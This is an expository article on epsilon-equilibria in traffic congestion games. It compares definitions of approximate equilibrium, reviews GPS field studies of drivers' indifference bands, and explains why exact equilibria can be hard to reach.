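# Epsilon-equilibria in congestion games: why they are used as predictions and whether they converge to exact equilibria

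## What are congestion games, and what is an epsilon-equilibrium?

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people sharing resources that get slower as more people use them. In the standard example, road traffic, the resources are stretches of road, each driver chooses a route made up of several stretches, and the time each stretch takes depends on how much traffic is on it. Packets in a telecommunications network can be modeled the same way. The resources do not have to form a network, as long as each player chooses some set of them. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, described the general class and proved that every game in it has at least one state in which no player can do better by switching alone.

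Such a state is an exact equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, and is the usual prediction of where traffic will settle. An epsilon-equilibrium (ε-equilibrium) is a looser prediction, in which every player's cost is within a small margin ε of the lowest cost that player could get. Researchers have measured ε in at least three ways, and how much looser the prediction is depends on which one they use.

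### Atomic games

An atomic congestion game has finitely many players, and each of them adds noticeably to the congestion. Write $E$ for the set of resources. Player $i$ picks a strategy $A_i$, a subset of $E$, from a list of subsets open to that player (for a driver, the routes from home to work). Each resource $e$ has a latency function $\ell_e$, which gives the time the resource takes when a given number of players use it. If $n_e(A)$ players use resource $e$ under the choices $A$, player $i$ pays

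$$c_i(A)=\sum_{e\in A_i}\ell_e(n_e(A)).$$

The choices $A$ form an exact equilibrium if $c_i(A)\le c_i(A_i',A_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $A_i'$. Here $A_{-i}$ is the other players' choices, which stay fixed when player $i$ switches.

The right-hand side has to include the load that the switching player adds to the new resources. For example, a driver who joins a road with five cars on it will be driving on a road with six. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, treats this as the main difference between games with large players and games with infinitesimal ones.

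Ten drivers each choose between two roads. The first road takes $k/10$ of an hour when $k$ drivers use it, and the second always takes an hour. If all ten use the first road, each needs an hour and nobody would save time by switching, so this is an exact equilibrium. Nine drivers on the first road and one on the second is also an exact equilibrium. The nine need 54 minutes and the tenth needs 60, but if the tenth switched, the first road would slow to 60 minutes. The total travel time is 9.1 driver-hours, compared with 10 when everyone uses the first road. With eight on the first road and two on the second, either of the two could cut their trip from 60 minutes to 54 by switching, so this is not an exact equilibrium.

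### Nonatomic games

With ten thousand drivers, one extra car hardly matters. Nonatomic games therefore treat traffic as a continuous flow of infinitesimal players, none of whom affects congestion alone. The players are divided into commodities, each with one origin and one destination. Commodity $i$ has demand $r_i$, the amount of traffic it must send, and a set of paths $\mathcal P_i$ to send it along. A flow $f$ puts an amount $f_P$ on each path $P$. The load $f_e$ on a resource is the sum of the flows on all paths through it, and the latency of a path is the sum of the latencies of its resources, $\ell_P(f)=\sum_{e\in P}\ell_e(f_e)$. Latency functions are continuous, nonnegative and nondecreasing. The social cost is the total travel time of all players, $C(f)=\sum_P f_P\,\ell_P(f)$.

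A flow is at exact equilibrium when, within each commodity, every path that carries traffic is at least as fast as every other path:

$$f_P>0\ \Longrightarrow\ \ell_P(f)\le \ell_{P'}(f)\quad\text{for all }P,P'\in\mathcal P_i.$$

This is a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who wrote in 1952 that at equilibrium "the journey times of all routes actually used are equal" and shorter than on any unused route. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) quotes the passage and traces the idea back to two-route examples by Kohl in 1841 and the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. The condition agrees with the atomic one. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) starts from the requirement that no small amount of flow $\delta$ gains by moving to another path, counting the delay it adds to that path. As $\delta$ goes to zero,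 this added delay disappears, which leaves Wardrop's condition.

The rest of this section uses Pigou's example in its now-standard form. One unit of traffic travels from a source to a destination over two parallel roads. The first has latency $x$ when it carries $x$ units. The second has constant latency 1, say one hour. Write $y$ for the share of traffic on the first road. That road then takes $y$ hours, which is less than an hour as long as anyone is on the second road, so the only exact equilibrium has $y=1$. Everybody takes the first road, and the trip takes an hour. The empty second road would also take an hour, which is why modern definitions require unused routes to be no faster, whereas Wardrop wrote that they were slower. The ten drivers above were playing an atomic version of this game, which had a second equilibrium with one driver on the constant road. That driver's share of the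 traffic goes to zero as the number of drivers grows.

### Potentials

Both kinds of game have a potential, a single function of the whole state whose minima are equilibria. For atomic games it is Rosenthal's,

$$\Phi(A)=\sum_{e\in E}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n_e(A)}\ell_e(j),$$

which fills each resource one player at a time and adds up the latencies along the way. For nonatomic games the sum over players becomes an integral over flow,

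$$\Phi(f)=\sum_{e\in E}\int_0^{f_e}\ell_e(x)\,dx.$$

This version comes from *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955). Rosenthal's potential changes by exactly the change in cost to the atomic player who switches, so at a minimum no player can lower their cost by switching. Beckmann's potential has a similar property for flow. Moving a small amount $dx$ from path $P$ to path $Q$ changes the potential by $(\ell_Q(f)-\ell_P(f))\,dx$, so at a minimum no path in use is slower than an alternative.

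In the ten-driver example, Rosenthal's potential is 5.5 when all ten drivers take the first road, 5.5 when nine do, and 5.6 when eight do. Going from eight to nine lowers the potential by 0.1 hours, which is the six minutes saved by the driver who switches. The potential is the same with nine drivers as with ten, which matches the two equilibria.

In the nonatomic case, the converse also holds. Beckmann's potential is convex because each latency function is nondecreasing. Roughgarden and Tardos use this to show that a flow is an exact equilibrium if and only if it minimises the potential, and that all exact equilibria have the same social cost. The construction assumes that the latency of a road depends only on the traffic on that road. This assumption can fail on real roads, for example at a junction where one stream of cars holds up another.

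Selfish drivers behave as if they were jointly minimising the potential rather than the social cost, which is their total travel time. On Pigou's roads the potential is $y^2/2+(1-y)$, which is smallest at the equilibrium, $y=1$. The social cost is $y^2+(1-y)$, which is smallest at $y=1/2$, where the average journey takes 45 minutes.

### Three meanings of ε

The most familiar way to relax the equilibrium condition is to allow every player a fixed amount of lost time. A flow is an additive ε-equilibrium if

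$$f_P>0\ \Longrightarrow\ \ell_P(f)\le \ell_{P'}(f)+\varepsilon$$

for all paths $P,P'$ of the same commodity. If latencies are in minutes, nobody is more than ε minutes slower than the fastest route under the current traffic.

The multiplicative rule allows a percentage instead:

$$f_P>0\ \Longrightarrow\ \ell_P(f)\le (1+\varepsilon)\,\ell_{P'}(f).$$

Roughgarden and Tardos motivate the multiplicative definition by supposing that travellers notice a difference between two paths only when the slower one takes more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as long as the faster. Christodoulou and colleagues prefer it because they study ratios of social costs, which do not depend on the unit of time, so ε should not depend on it either. An additive ε of 1 minute becomes 60 when latencies are measured in seconds, but a multiplicative ε of 1% stays 1%. Cheng and Jiang (2026) still use the multiplicative definition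 for nonatomic games throughout *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* The definition behaves oddly when the fastest route takes no time. It then allows no loss, because $1+\varepsilon$ times zero is zero.

Both rules also apply to atomic games, where the cost of a new route again includes the player's own effect on it. In the ten-driver game with eight drivers on the first road, a driver on the second road has a cost of 1 and could lower it to 0.9 by switching. That state is therefore an additive ε-equilibrium when ε is at least 0.1, and a multiplicative one when ε is at least 1/9.

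The average rule drops the promise to each individual. It adds up how much time everybody loses compared with the fastest available path, and bounds the sum:

$$\sum_P f_P\,\ell_P(f)\;-\;\sum_i r_i\min_{P\in\mathcal P_i}\ell_P(f)\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010), in *Routing Without Regret*, call such a flow an average-ε-Nash equilibrium. They fix the total traffic at one unit, so the total and average excess are equal. With more traffic, one has to say whether ε bounds the total or the average. They needed a rule of this kind because they study drivers who learn from experience and so sometimes have to try a bad road. On any given day a few drivers will therefore do badly, and a rule that covers every driver would fail however well the rest had chosen.

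Wu and Möhring (2021) state the same condition differently in *A sensitivity analysis of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games*. They fix all latencies at their values under $f$ and require that $\sum_P \ell_P(f)(f_P-g_P)\le\varepsilon$ for every other feasible flow $g$. The left-hand side is largest when $g$ sends each commodity down its fastest path under these fixed latencies, and it then equals the total excess travel time. They use this form because exact equilibria satisfy an inequality of the same form, which makes the two kinds of flow easy to compare.

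Some drivers can lose a lot of time even when the total is small. Blum and colleagues note that at most a $\sqrt\varepsilon$ share of the traffic can gain more than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ by switching, since otherwise that share's losses alone would exceed ε. Smaller groups can lose much more. With ε = 0.01 hours, one driver in a thousand could take ten hours longer than the fastest route, and the total could still be within the limit.

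### The three rules on Pigou's two roads

On Pigou's network, all three rules can be checked with one line of algebra. If a share $y<1$ of drivers takes the first road, they need $y$ hours and are on the fastest route, so they lose nothing. Drivers on the second road need one hour, so they lose $1-y$ hours.

The additive rule requires $1-y\le\varepsilon$, so at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the traffic is on the first road. The multiplicative rule requires $1\le(1+\varepsilon)y$, so the share is at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is close to $1-\varepsilon$ when ε is small. Under the average rule, a share $1-y$ of the drivers each lose $1-y$, so the total loss is $(1-y)^2$. The rule requires $(1-y)^2\le\varepsilon$, which gives only $y\ge 1-\sqrt\varepsilon$.

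| Rule | Least share on the first road | Most on the second road, ε = 0.01 | Most on the second road, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $1-\varepsilon$ | 1% | 0.01% |
| Multiplicative | $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Average | $1-\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 10% | 1% |

With ε = 0.01, the additive rule allows at most 1% of drivers to be on the wrong road, and each of them loses at most 36 seconds. The average rule allows 10% of drivers to lose 0.1 of an hour (six minutes) each, which averages 36 seconds across all drivers.

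This is why the choice of definition changes the rate of convergence. Under all three definitions, the flow approaches the exact equilibrium as ε goes to zero. Its possible distance from that equilibrium shrinks in proportion to ε under the additive and multiplicative definitions, but in proportion to the square root of ε under the average definition. Dividing ε by 100 divides the possible distance by 100 in the additive case but by only 10 in the average case.

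Under the average rule, a driver's loss can be of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, although Wu and Möhring summarise it as order ε. They observe that no used path is slower than an alternative by more than ε divided by the smallest flow on any used path. This bound is of order ε if the smallest flow is fixed, but the smallest flow can shrink along with ε. In the split they use on Pigou's network, $1-\sqrt\varepsilon$ on one road and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on the other, the smallest flow is $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The bound on each driver's loss is then $\varepsilon/\sqrt\varepsilon=\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is also the actual loss for the drivers on the slower road.

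Conversely, every additive ε-equilibrium is also an average one with the same ε, because if nobody loses more than ε and there is one unit of traffic, the total loss is at most ε. A proof that average ε-equilibria converge therefore covers additive ones too, though the rate it gives may be too pessimistic. On Pigou's roads, it would allow for an error of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the true error is at most ε. A multiplicative ε-equilibrium is an additive one whose margin is ε times the latency of the fastest path, so the conversion depends on the length of the journey. For ε = 0.01, the margin is 36 seconds if the fastest path takes an hour and six seconds if it takes ten minutes.

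### Two questions

Why use ε-equilibria as predictions when the exact equilibrium is simple to define and, in nonatomic games, can be found by solving a convex minimisation problem? And do ε-equilibria approach the exact equilibrium as ε goes to zero?

Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch (2024) raise both questions in *Convergence of Approximate and Packet Routing Equilibria to Nash Flows Over Time*. They treat the morning rush hour as a game that the same people play every day. They find it implausible that this repetition always leads to an exact equilibrium, and much more plausible that it ends with nobody on a route far slower than their quickest. If that is right, the usefulness of the exact equilibrium depends on whether ε-equilibria converge to it as ε shrinks. If they do, a planner can compute the exact equilibrium and trust it as an approximation to what drivers really do. If some of them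 stay far away however small ε gets, the exact equilibrium could be a poor forecast even of drivers who are almost perfectly rational.

Pigou's network has only two roads and one commodity and does not model time, so it is too simple to show whether ε-equilibria converge to exact equilibria in general. Olver and colleagues study a model in which queues grow and shrink over time. They were the first to prove convergence in that model, and they did so for a single commodity.

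## Why expect drivers to accept routes that are only nearly the fastest?

At an exact equilibrium, no driver could save even a second by switching routes. To choose such a route deliberately, a driver would have to know how long each possible route will take that morning. In a network with queues, as Olver and colleagues point out, this depends on the queues the driver will meet on reaching each road, and some of those have not formed when the driver sets off.

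Working out the best route also takes effort. Di and Liu (2016), in *Boundedly rational route choice behavior*, review an experiment by Hiraoka and colleagues, who had drivers think aloud while choosing a route. The drivers considered travel time and comfort, but they cared most about making the decision easy, and they settled on the first route they found that met their criteria. *The impact of complexity in the built environment on vehicular routing behavior* (2024), a study of taxis in Beijing, notes that drivers may avoid the best route if finding it takes complicated planning.

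Drivers who follow habit avoid the effort of choosing a route. Di and Liu also describe a simulator experiment by Lotan with ten drivers who knew the roads of Newton, Massachusetts, and fifteen who did not. Most of the ten ignored all but the most striking traffic information and kept to their usual routes, whether or not these were the fastest. Even a driver with perfect information may not care about a small gain. In laboratory experiments by the transport researcher Hani Mahmassani and colleagues, commuters who were shown the travel times of all routes did not always switch to a faster one.

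Navigation apps supply much of the missing information. In a 2022 survey in Vienna, analysed in Wagner and Winkler's *The potential impact of Google Maps on mode choices* (2025), almost 80% of respondents said they used Google Maps regularly. But drivers don't always follow an app's advice. Samson and Sumi's *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) studied 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, who took the recommended route when they were in a hurry, though many otherwise preferred roads they knew. Some designers of guidance systems now allow for this. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) assumes that travellers who decline a recommendation take the route that would be shortest on empty roads, which stands in for the familiar one. Apps could also recommend slower routes deliberately. Cheng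 and Jiang suggest that platforms could use drivers' tolerance for small delays to steer traffic into better patterns.

### Satisficing and the indifference band

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a theory of this kind of behaviour, called satisficing, in the 1950s. He argued that people look for an option that is good enough, stop when they find one, and lower their standard if nothing meets it. Satisficing is part of a wider theory, bounded rationality, about how people choose when their knowledge and computing power are limited.

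Roy Radner applied a similar idea to competing firms in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives* (1980). A few firms sell in the same market for a fixed number of periods. If they all maximise profit exactly, collusion fails because no firm has a reason to hold back output in the last period, so none has a reason to do so in the period before, and so on back to the start. Radner supposed instead that each firm is content if its average profit is within ε of the best it could get. Cheating near the end then adds too little to a firm's average profit to tempt it, and if the game is long enough, the firms can collude for nearly all of it. A tolerance that costs each firm almost nothing can therefore lead to an outcome far from the exact equilibrium.

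Mahmassani and Chang introduced satisficing to traffic modelling in 1987. Their model had a single route, and commuters chose only when to leave home. They called the result a boundedly rational user equilibrium. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the version for route choice, which is the same as the additive ε-equilibrium. The margin ε is called the indifference band. Some researchers measure it as a percentage of travel time, which gives the multiplicative version.

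One can also start from a traffic pattern and ask how wide the band must be to account for it. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) defines this width, in the notation used here, as

$$\varepsilon(f)=\max_{i}\ \max_{\substack{P,Q\in\mathcal P_i\\ f_P>0}}\bigl(\ell_P(f)-\ell_Q(f)\bigr).$$

A flow $f$ is a boundedly rational user equilibrium exactly when the band is at least $\varepsilon(f)$. Because $\varepsilon(f)$ is a maximum, a small amount of traffic on one very slow route is enough to make it large.

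The textbook justifies the band on the grounds that drivers switch routes only if the new one is sufficiently faster than their present one. Drivers whose routes are already within the band keep them, so the final traffic pattern depends partly on the initial one.

### Field evidence

*Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (Zhu and Levinson, 2015) compares the routes commuters drove with the fastest route for each trip. Zhu and Levinson put GPS devices in the cars of 190 commuters in Minneapolis–St. Paul in 2008 and got usable data from 143. These drivers made 25,157 trips over a period of up to thirteen weeks, including 6,059 between home and work. To find the fastest routes, Zhu and Levinson averaged the speeds recorded by these cars on each road by time of day.

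Only 34% of all trips, and 13.5% of commutes, followed the fastest route from end to end. But on about half of all trips the chosen route was less than 30 seconds slower than the fastest, and on almost 90% it was less than five minutes slower. About 30% of commutes and 55% of other trips came within 5% of the fastest time, and about 70% of commutes and 80% of other trips came within 20%. Counting how many drivers take the fastest route therefore makes traffic look further from equilibrium than it is, since many different routes take almost the same time.

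Some of the longer detours were probably not mistakes. A short stop with the engine running did not count as the end of a trip, so a parent who dropped off a child on the way to work would appear to have chosen a bad route. The method also tends to exaggerate losses because, among many routes with uncertain travel times, the one with the lowest estimate is often one whose estimate is too low.

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, compared the trips of neighbours instead of estimating the fastest route. Their data came from sensors that 15,875 students in Singapore carried for up to four days. They grouped students who lived in the same 400-metre area, left within the same 20 minutes for the same school, and used the same type of transport, private or public. A student's loss was the extra time their trip took compared with the fastest student's trip in the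 group. Among the students who were not the fastest in their group, the median loss was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on trips that averaged around 29 minutes. For 95% of students the loss was at most 22 minutes. Habit was also strong, with about 94% of the students who used the same means of transport every day also taking the same route.

The comparison can understate the loss, because it misses any faster route that no neighbour used. It can also overstate the loss by including bad luck, for example when two students take the same bus line and one has just missed a bus. An earlier version, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), used Google Directions as the benchmark instead. Students' total recorded travel time was 1.11 times Google's estimate for heavy traffic and 1.22 times its estimate for light traffic. The ratio was about 1 for public transport but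 1.40 to 1.94 for cars.

Both studies measured how much time people lose, and a bridge collapse in Minneapolis made it possible to estimate how much they are willing to lose. The I-35W bridge over the Mississippi, which 140,000 people used each day, collapsed in August 2007. Its replacement opened in the same place in September 2008 but attracted only about 100,000 trips a day. Di, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference bands for boundedly rational route switching*, argue that the recession reduced travel too little to explain the shortfall. From the same GPS data that Zhu and Levinson used, they picked out 78 commuters who could save time by taking the new bridge. Of these, 47 switched to it and 31 did not. The switchers saved 13% of their travel time on average, and the others would have saved 5.4%.

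In their model, commuters switch when the saving they perceive is greater than their indifference band. Both the perception and the band vary randomly from person to person. If $M$ is the saving as a share of the old travel time, the fitted probability of switching is

$$\Pr(\text{switch})=\Phi\bigl(2.90+0.97\ln M\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A commuter who could save 5% has an even chance of switching, and one who could save 10% switches with a probability of about three in four. The average band comes out at 6.56%, a little over a minute on the 17.5-minute commute that was typical of the group.

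A second version of the model lets the band vary by commuter, and its estimates range from about 1% to about 19%. Experience made a large difference. Of the 44 regular users of the old bridge, 36 switched to the new one, compared with only 11 of the other 34 commuters. Fear of driving on the bridge also widened the band, although only 12 of the 78 commuters reported it and the estimate is uncertain. The 6.56% figure is only a rough estimate, because the sample is small and travel times were estimated rather than measured for commuters who never tried the new bridge.

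### How large is ε?

| Study | What it measures | Typical value | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Levinson | Time lost against the estimated fastest route | Under 30 seconds on half of trips | Over 5 minutes on about 10% of trips |
| Monnot and colleagues | Time lost against the fastest neighbour | Median 4 min 40 s | Over 22 minutes for 5% of students |
| Di and colleagues | Saving needed to prompt a switch | 6.56% on average | About 19% |

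For a typical driver in Minneapolis, these figures suggest a small ε of about a minute, or 5% of the journey. To cover nine trips in ten, ε has to be about five minutes, which is a fifth of the region's average commute of 24 minutes and hard to call small. Other estimates are also higher than 5%. Di and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that put the band at 18–19%. They also cite Tang and Levinson's *An empirical study of the deviation between actual and shortest travel time paths* (2015), which used TomTom data and found that more than half of commutes were at least five minutes slower than the fastest route. Zhu and Levinson had found that almost 90% of trips in the same region were less than five minutes slower, so the estimate of ε depends heavily on how one estimates the fastest time.

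The additive and multiplicative rules require ε to bound every traveller's loss, but no moderate ε does. Monnot and colleagues therefore define an (ε, δ)-equilibrium, in which all but a share δ of travellers lose at most ε. The Singapore data satisfy this with ε = 22 minutes and δ = 0.05. The average rule does not require a bound on every traveller's loss either.

Measured losses indicate how close traffic is to equilibrium now, while the band indicates how far it could drift before drivers react. For example, a driver who happens to be on the fastest route loses nothing, but might have tolerated a route two minutes slower. Neither the losses nor the band goes to zero in real traffic, so a theorem about the limit ε → 0 is useful to a planner only if an ε of 5% is close enough to zero on the planner's network.

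### Objections

Some drivers prefer a slower route. Researchers writing in The Conversation list fuel consumption, reliability, simplicity and pleasure among their reasons. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, model such preferences using data on 131,792 car trips in Seoul. They assume that every driver takes the route with the lowest perceived cost, and that perceived costs vary with the driver, the trip and the traffic. Many sets of costs explain the same route. Doubling every cost, for instance, doesn't change which route has the lowest. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the perceived costs close to measured travel times. Without some such restriction, one could explain any route after the fact by choosing suitable costs.

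Preferences do not invalidate ε-equilibria as long as they are mild. Suppose drivers minimise $\ell_P(f)+p_P$, where $p_P$ is the nuisance of path $P$ in minutes and lies between 0 and ε. If a driver chooses $P$ over $Q$, then

$$\ell_P(f)\le \ell_Q(f)+p_Q-p_P\le \ell_Q(f)+\varepsilon,$$

so the flow is an additive ε-equilibrium, and one need not know whether the lost minutes come from taste or error. The distinction still matters for forecasting. If many drivers dislike the same bridge, they all deviate in the same direction, and a planner who knows this should add the dislike to the cost of the bridge rather than widen ε. It matters for policy as well, because better traffic information can correct a mistake but will not change a taste.

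Drivers also differ in their ε. If each stays within a personal band, the flow is still an ε-equilibrium for the widest band in the population, so results about ε-equilibria still apply. In Minneapolis, that would mean using 19% instead of 6.56%. The average rule allows a smaller ε, because the average loss is at most the average band when all the fastest routes take about the same time.

The most serious objection is that an ε-equilibrium is usually one of many. An exact equilibrium gives a planner one traffic forecast for each road, at least when travel times strictly increase with traffic, while the set of ε-equilibria gives a range. Mahmassani and Chang called this lack of uniqueness "the most disturbing question", according to *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (Li, Wang and Nie, 2024). The set of ε-equilibria can also have a complicated shape. Di, Liu, Pang and Ban (2013)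 showed that increasing ε can bring in routes that nobody uses at the exact equilibrium.

The exact equilibrium gives a single forecast, but that forecast can be wrong. When the replacement bridge opened in Minneapolis, the road network and demand were almost the same as before the collapse. The exact equilibrium therefore predicts that traffic on the bridge would return to nearly its old level, but it stayed lower. Guo and Liu (2011), in *Bounded Rationality and Irreversible Network Change*, reproduced the shortfall reasonably well with a model in which drivers have an indifference band. Drivers in the model take other routes while the bridge is closed, and some find those routes good enough to keep. The model allows many possible flows, and the history of the closure determines which one occurs.

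When the history is unknown, a planner can consider every flow within the band. *On Network Congestion Reduction* does this by calculating the worst social cost any of them could have. Another option is stochastic user equilibrium, which Daganzo and Sheffi introduced in 1977. It adds random errors to the travel times that drivers perceive and has everyone choose the route that seems fastest. This usually gives a single forecast, but the modeller has to specify the distribution of the errors, whereas an ε-equilibrium needs only a limit on the loss. Li and colleagues defend the exact equilibrium with a learning model in which imperfect drivers eventually reach it.

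Drivers' deviations from the fastest routes may also partly cancel out. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, analysed one weekday of GPS data from taxis in Shenzhen. Only 28% of trips exactly followed the fastest route under the measured traffic conditions, or 38% if up to a tenth of the route could differ. Yet the taxis' combined loads across the network were fairly similar to what they would have been if every taxi had taken its fastest route. Taxi drivers know the city well, so other traffic might match less closely.

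How much the range matters depends on the roads. Take two parallel roads that each need 30 minutes when empty and $a$ minutes more when they carry all the traffic, with the delay growing in proportion to the load. At the exact equilibrium half the traffic uses each. If a share $y$ takes the first road, the travel times differ by $a|2y-1|$ minutes, so a band of ε minutes allows every split with

$$|2y-1|\le \frac{\varepsilon}{a}.$$

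Let ε be one minute. On roads that congest quickly, with $a=20$, the first road carries between 47.5% and 52.5% of the traffic, which is precise enough for planning. With $a=1$, any split is possible, including everyone on the same road. We then can't predict the traffic on each road, but we can still predict travel time well, because the average trip takes between 30.5 and 31 minutes whatever the split.

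The prediction is precise only if the whole set of ε-equilibria is small, so a useful convergence theorem has to show that even the ε-equilibrium furthest from the exact equilibrium approaches it as ε shrinks. Finding one ε-equilibrium close to the exact equilibrium is not enough, because the exact equilibrium is itself an ε-equilibrium.

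## Can players reach an exact equilibrium, and does one always exist?

Drivers may not reach an exact equilibrium even if they tolerate no loss. Reaching one can take far too long, and when players differ in size, one may not exist. This is a second reason to predict ε-equilibria.

### Improvement steps

Rosenthal proved that atomic congestion games have pure equilibria, in which each player sticks to a single strategy instead of choosing at random. Players can reach one by switching strategies one at a time, as long as each switch lowers the switching player's cost. Each switch lowers Rosenthal's potential by the same amount as it lowers that player's cost, so the players never return to an earlier state. There are finitely many states, so the switching must eventually stop, and it can only stop when no player can gain by switching.

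In the game with ten drivers, every travel time is a whole number of six-minute units. In these units, the potential is 100 when everyone is on the second road, and its minimum is 55. Each switch lowers the potential by at least one unit, so the drivers need at most 45 switches, though in fact they need only nine.

The same argument gives a useless bound when latencies are large numbers. A number with 100 binary digits can exceed $10^{30}$, so the bound can exceed $10^{30}$ switches even for a game that fits on one page. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that such long sequences do occur. Chien and Sinclair point out in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* that in some games, even the shortest sequence of improving switches from certain starting states to an equilibrium is exponentially long in the number of players.

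Fabrikant and colleagues also proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change would improve. Checking whether an improving change exists must be easy, but the chain of improvements may be very long. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for finding equilibria would make all of them quick to solve, which researchers consider unlikely. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2023) stresses that the existence of exponentially long improvement sequences, by contrast, doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

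A game from the hardness proof shows why an exact equilibrium can be hard to find. Each player joins either the red team or the blue team. Certain trios of players have a penalty, which each member incurs if all three join the same team. To write this as a congestion game, give each trio a red resource and a blue resource, which its members use when they join that team. Each resource imposes nothing on one or two users and the trio's penalty on each of three. The potential is then the sum of the penalties of all trios whose members are on the same team, with each trio counted once. A player who changes teams to escape one penalty may trigger others, and when the penalties differ greatly in size, the same players can switch back and forth an enormous number of times before the potential stops falling.

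If each player uses a single resource, as on parallel roads, improvement steps reach an equilibrium in polynomial time, according to *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024). If all players travel through a network from the same origin to the same destination, an algorithm can compute an equilibrium quickly, though the players might not find one as quickly by themselves. With several origins and destinations, the problem is PLS-complete even for linear latencies, which makes a fast algorithm unlikely. A fast algorithm is also unlikely when players can randomise, because *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) cites a proof that computing a possibly mixed equilibrium is complete for a related class, CLS.

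### Fast convergence when everyone has the same options

Chien and Sinclair asked what happens if players ignore small gains. In their definition, a state is an ε-equilibrium if no player can cut their cost by more than a share ε of what they pay now:

$$c_i(A_i',A_{-i})\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,c_i(A)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and strategy } A_i'.$$

This ε measures the possible saving as a fraction of the player's current cost, whereas the multiplicative rule measures it as a fraction of the cost of the best alternative. For the driver who could go from 60 minutes to 54, ε is 0.1 under this definition and 1/9 under the multiplicative rule.

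Players move one at a time and only when they can save more than the share ε. If several can, the one with the largest percentage saving goes first. The theorem needs two conditions. The game must be symmetric, so that all players choose from the same list of strategies, and every resource must satisfy a bounded-jump condition: for some $\alpha\ge 1$, one more user multiplies its latency by at most $\alpha$,

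$$\ell_e(t+1)\le\alpha\,\ell_e(t)\quad\text{for all } t\ge1.$$

A latency proportional to the number of users satisfies this with $\alpha=2$, and even exponential growth is allowed. Latencies are whole numbers. If there are $n$ players and none ever pays more than $C$, the players reach an ε-equilibrium from any starting state in at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{n\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\ln(nC)\right\rceil$$

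steps.

The proof shows that every move reduces the potential $\Phi$ by at least a fixed percentage. The potential is never more than the sum of all players' costs, so the highest cost among the $n$ players is at least $\Phi/n$. The player who moves may have a lower cost, but lower by at most a factor of $\alpha$. By symmetry, any other player could make the same move, and by the bounded-jump condition that player's resulting cost would be at most $\alpha$ times the mover's new cost. A player whose current cost is more than $\alpha$ times the mover's current cost would therefore get a larger percentage reduction from the same move, and would have moved first. So the mover's current cost is at least $\Phi/(\alpha n)$, and the move reduces it by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. The potential falls by the same amount, so each move multiplies it by less than $1-\varepsilon/(\alpha n)$. Since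 the potential starts at $nC$ or less and can't fall below 1, this gives the bound on the number of moves.

For 100 drivers with $\alpha=2$, ε = 0.05 and trips of at most 3,600 seconds, the bound is about 51,000 steps, or roughly 500 per driver. By comparison, the game has $10^{100}$ states if each driver chooses among ten routes. Halving ε doubles the bound, and at ε = 0 it becomes infinite.

The order of moves hardly matters. Chien and Sinclair prove a similar bound when an adversary picks who may move next, provided everyone gets a turn within some fixed number of steps. They also let each player have their own tolerance. A player with tolerance ε then has a move available roughly on the order of $n\alpha\ln(nC)/\varepsilon$ times, whatever the other players' tolerances. But that player may wait a very long time for one of those moves. In one of Chien and Sinclair's examples, players with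 smaller tolerances first make an exponentially long sequence of moves.

Finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete even for symmetric games with $\alpha=2$, so allowing a small tolerance makes an intractable problem easy in this class. To satisfy the bounded-jump condition, Chien and Sinclair add constants to the latencies of a known hard game. They caution that this does not change the exact equilibria but makes every saving a smaller percentage of a player's total latency, so an approximate equilibrium of the new game may have little to do with the original game.

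### Hardness when players have different options

Commuters in a city don't all share an origin and a destination, and the theorem fails without this symmetry. In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008), Skopalik and Vöcking prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a general congestion game is PLS-complete for any constant factor. Even if players only move when they can cut their cost to a hundredth, the problem remains as hard as finding an exact equilibrium. Some games with bounded jumps also have states from which every sequence of such moves is exponentially long. Players can no longer copy one another's moves, so those with low costs may keep switching without lowering the potential much.

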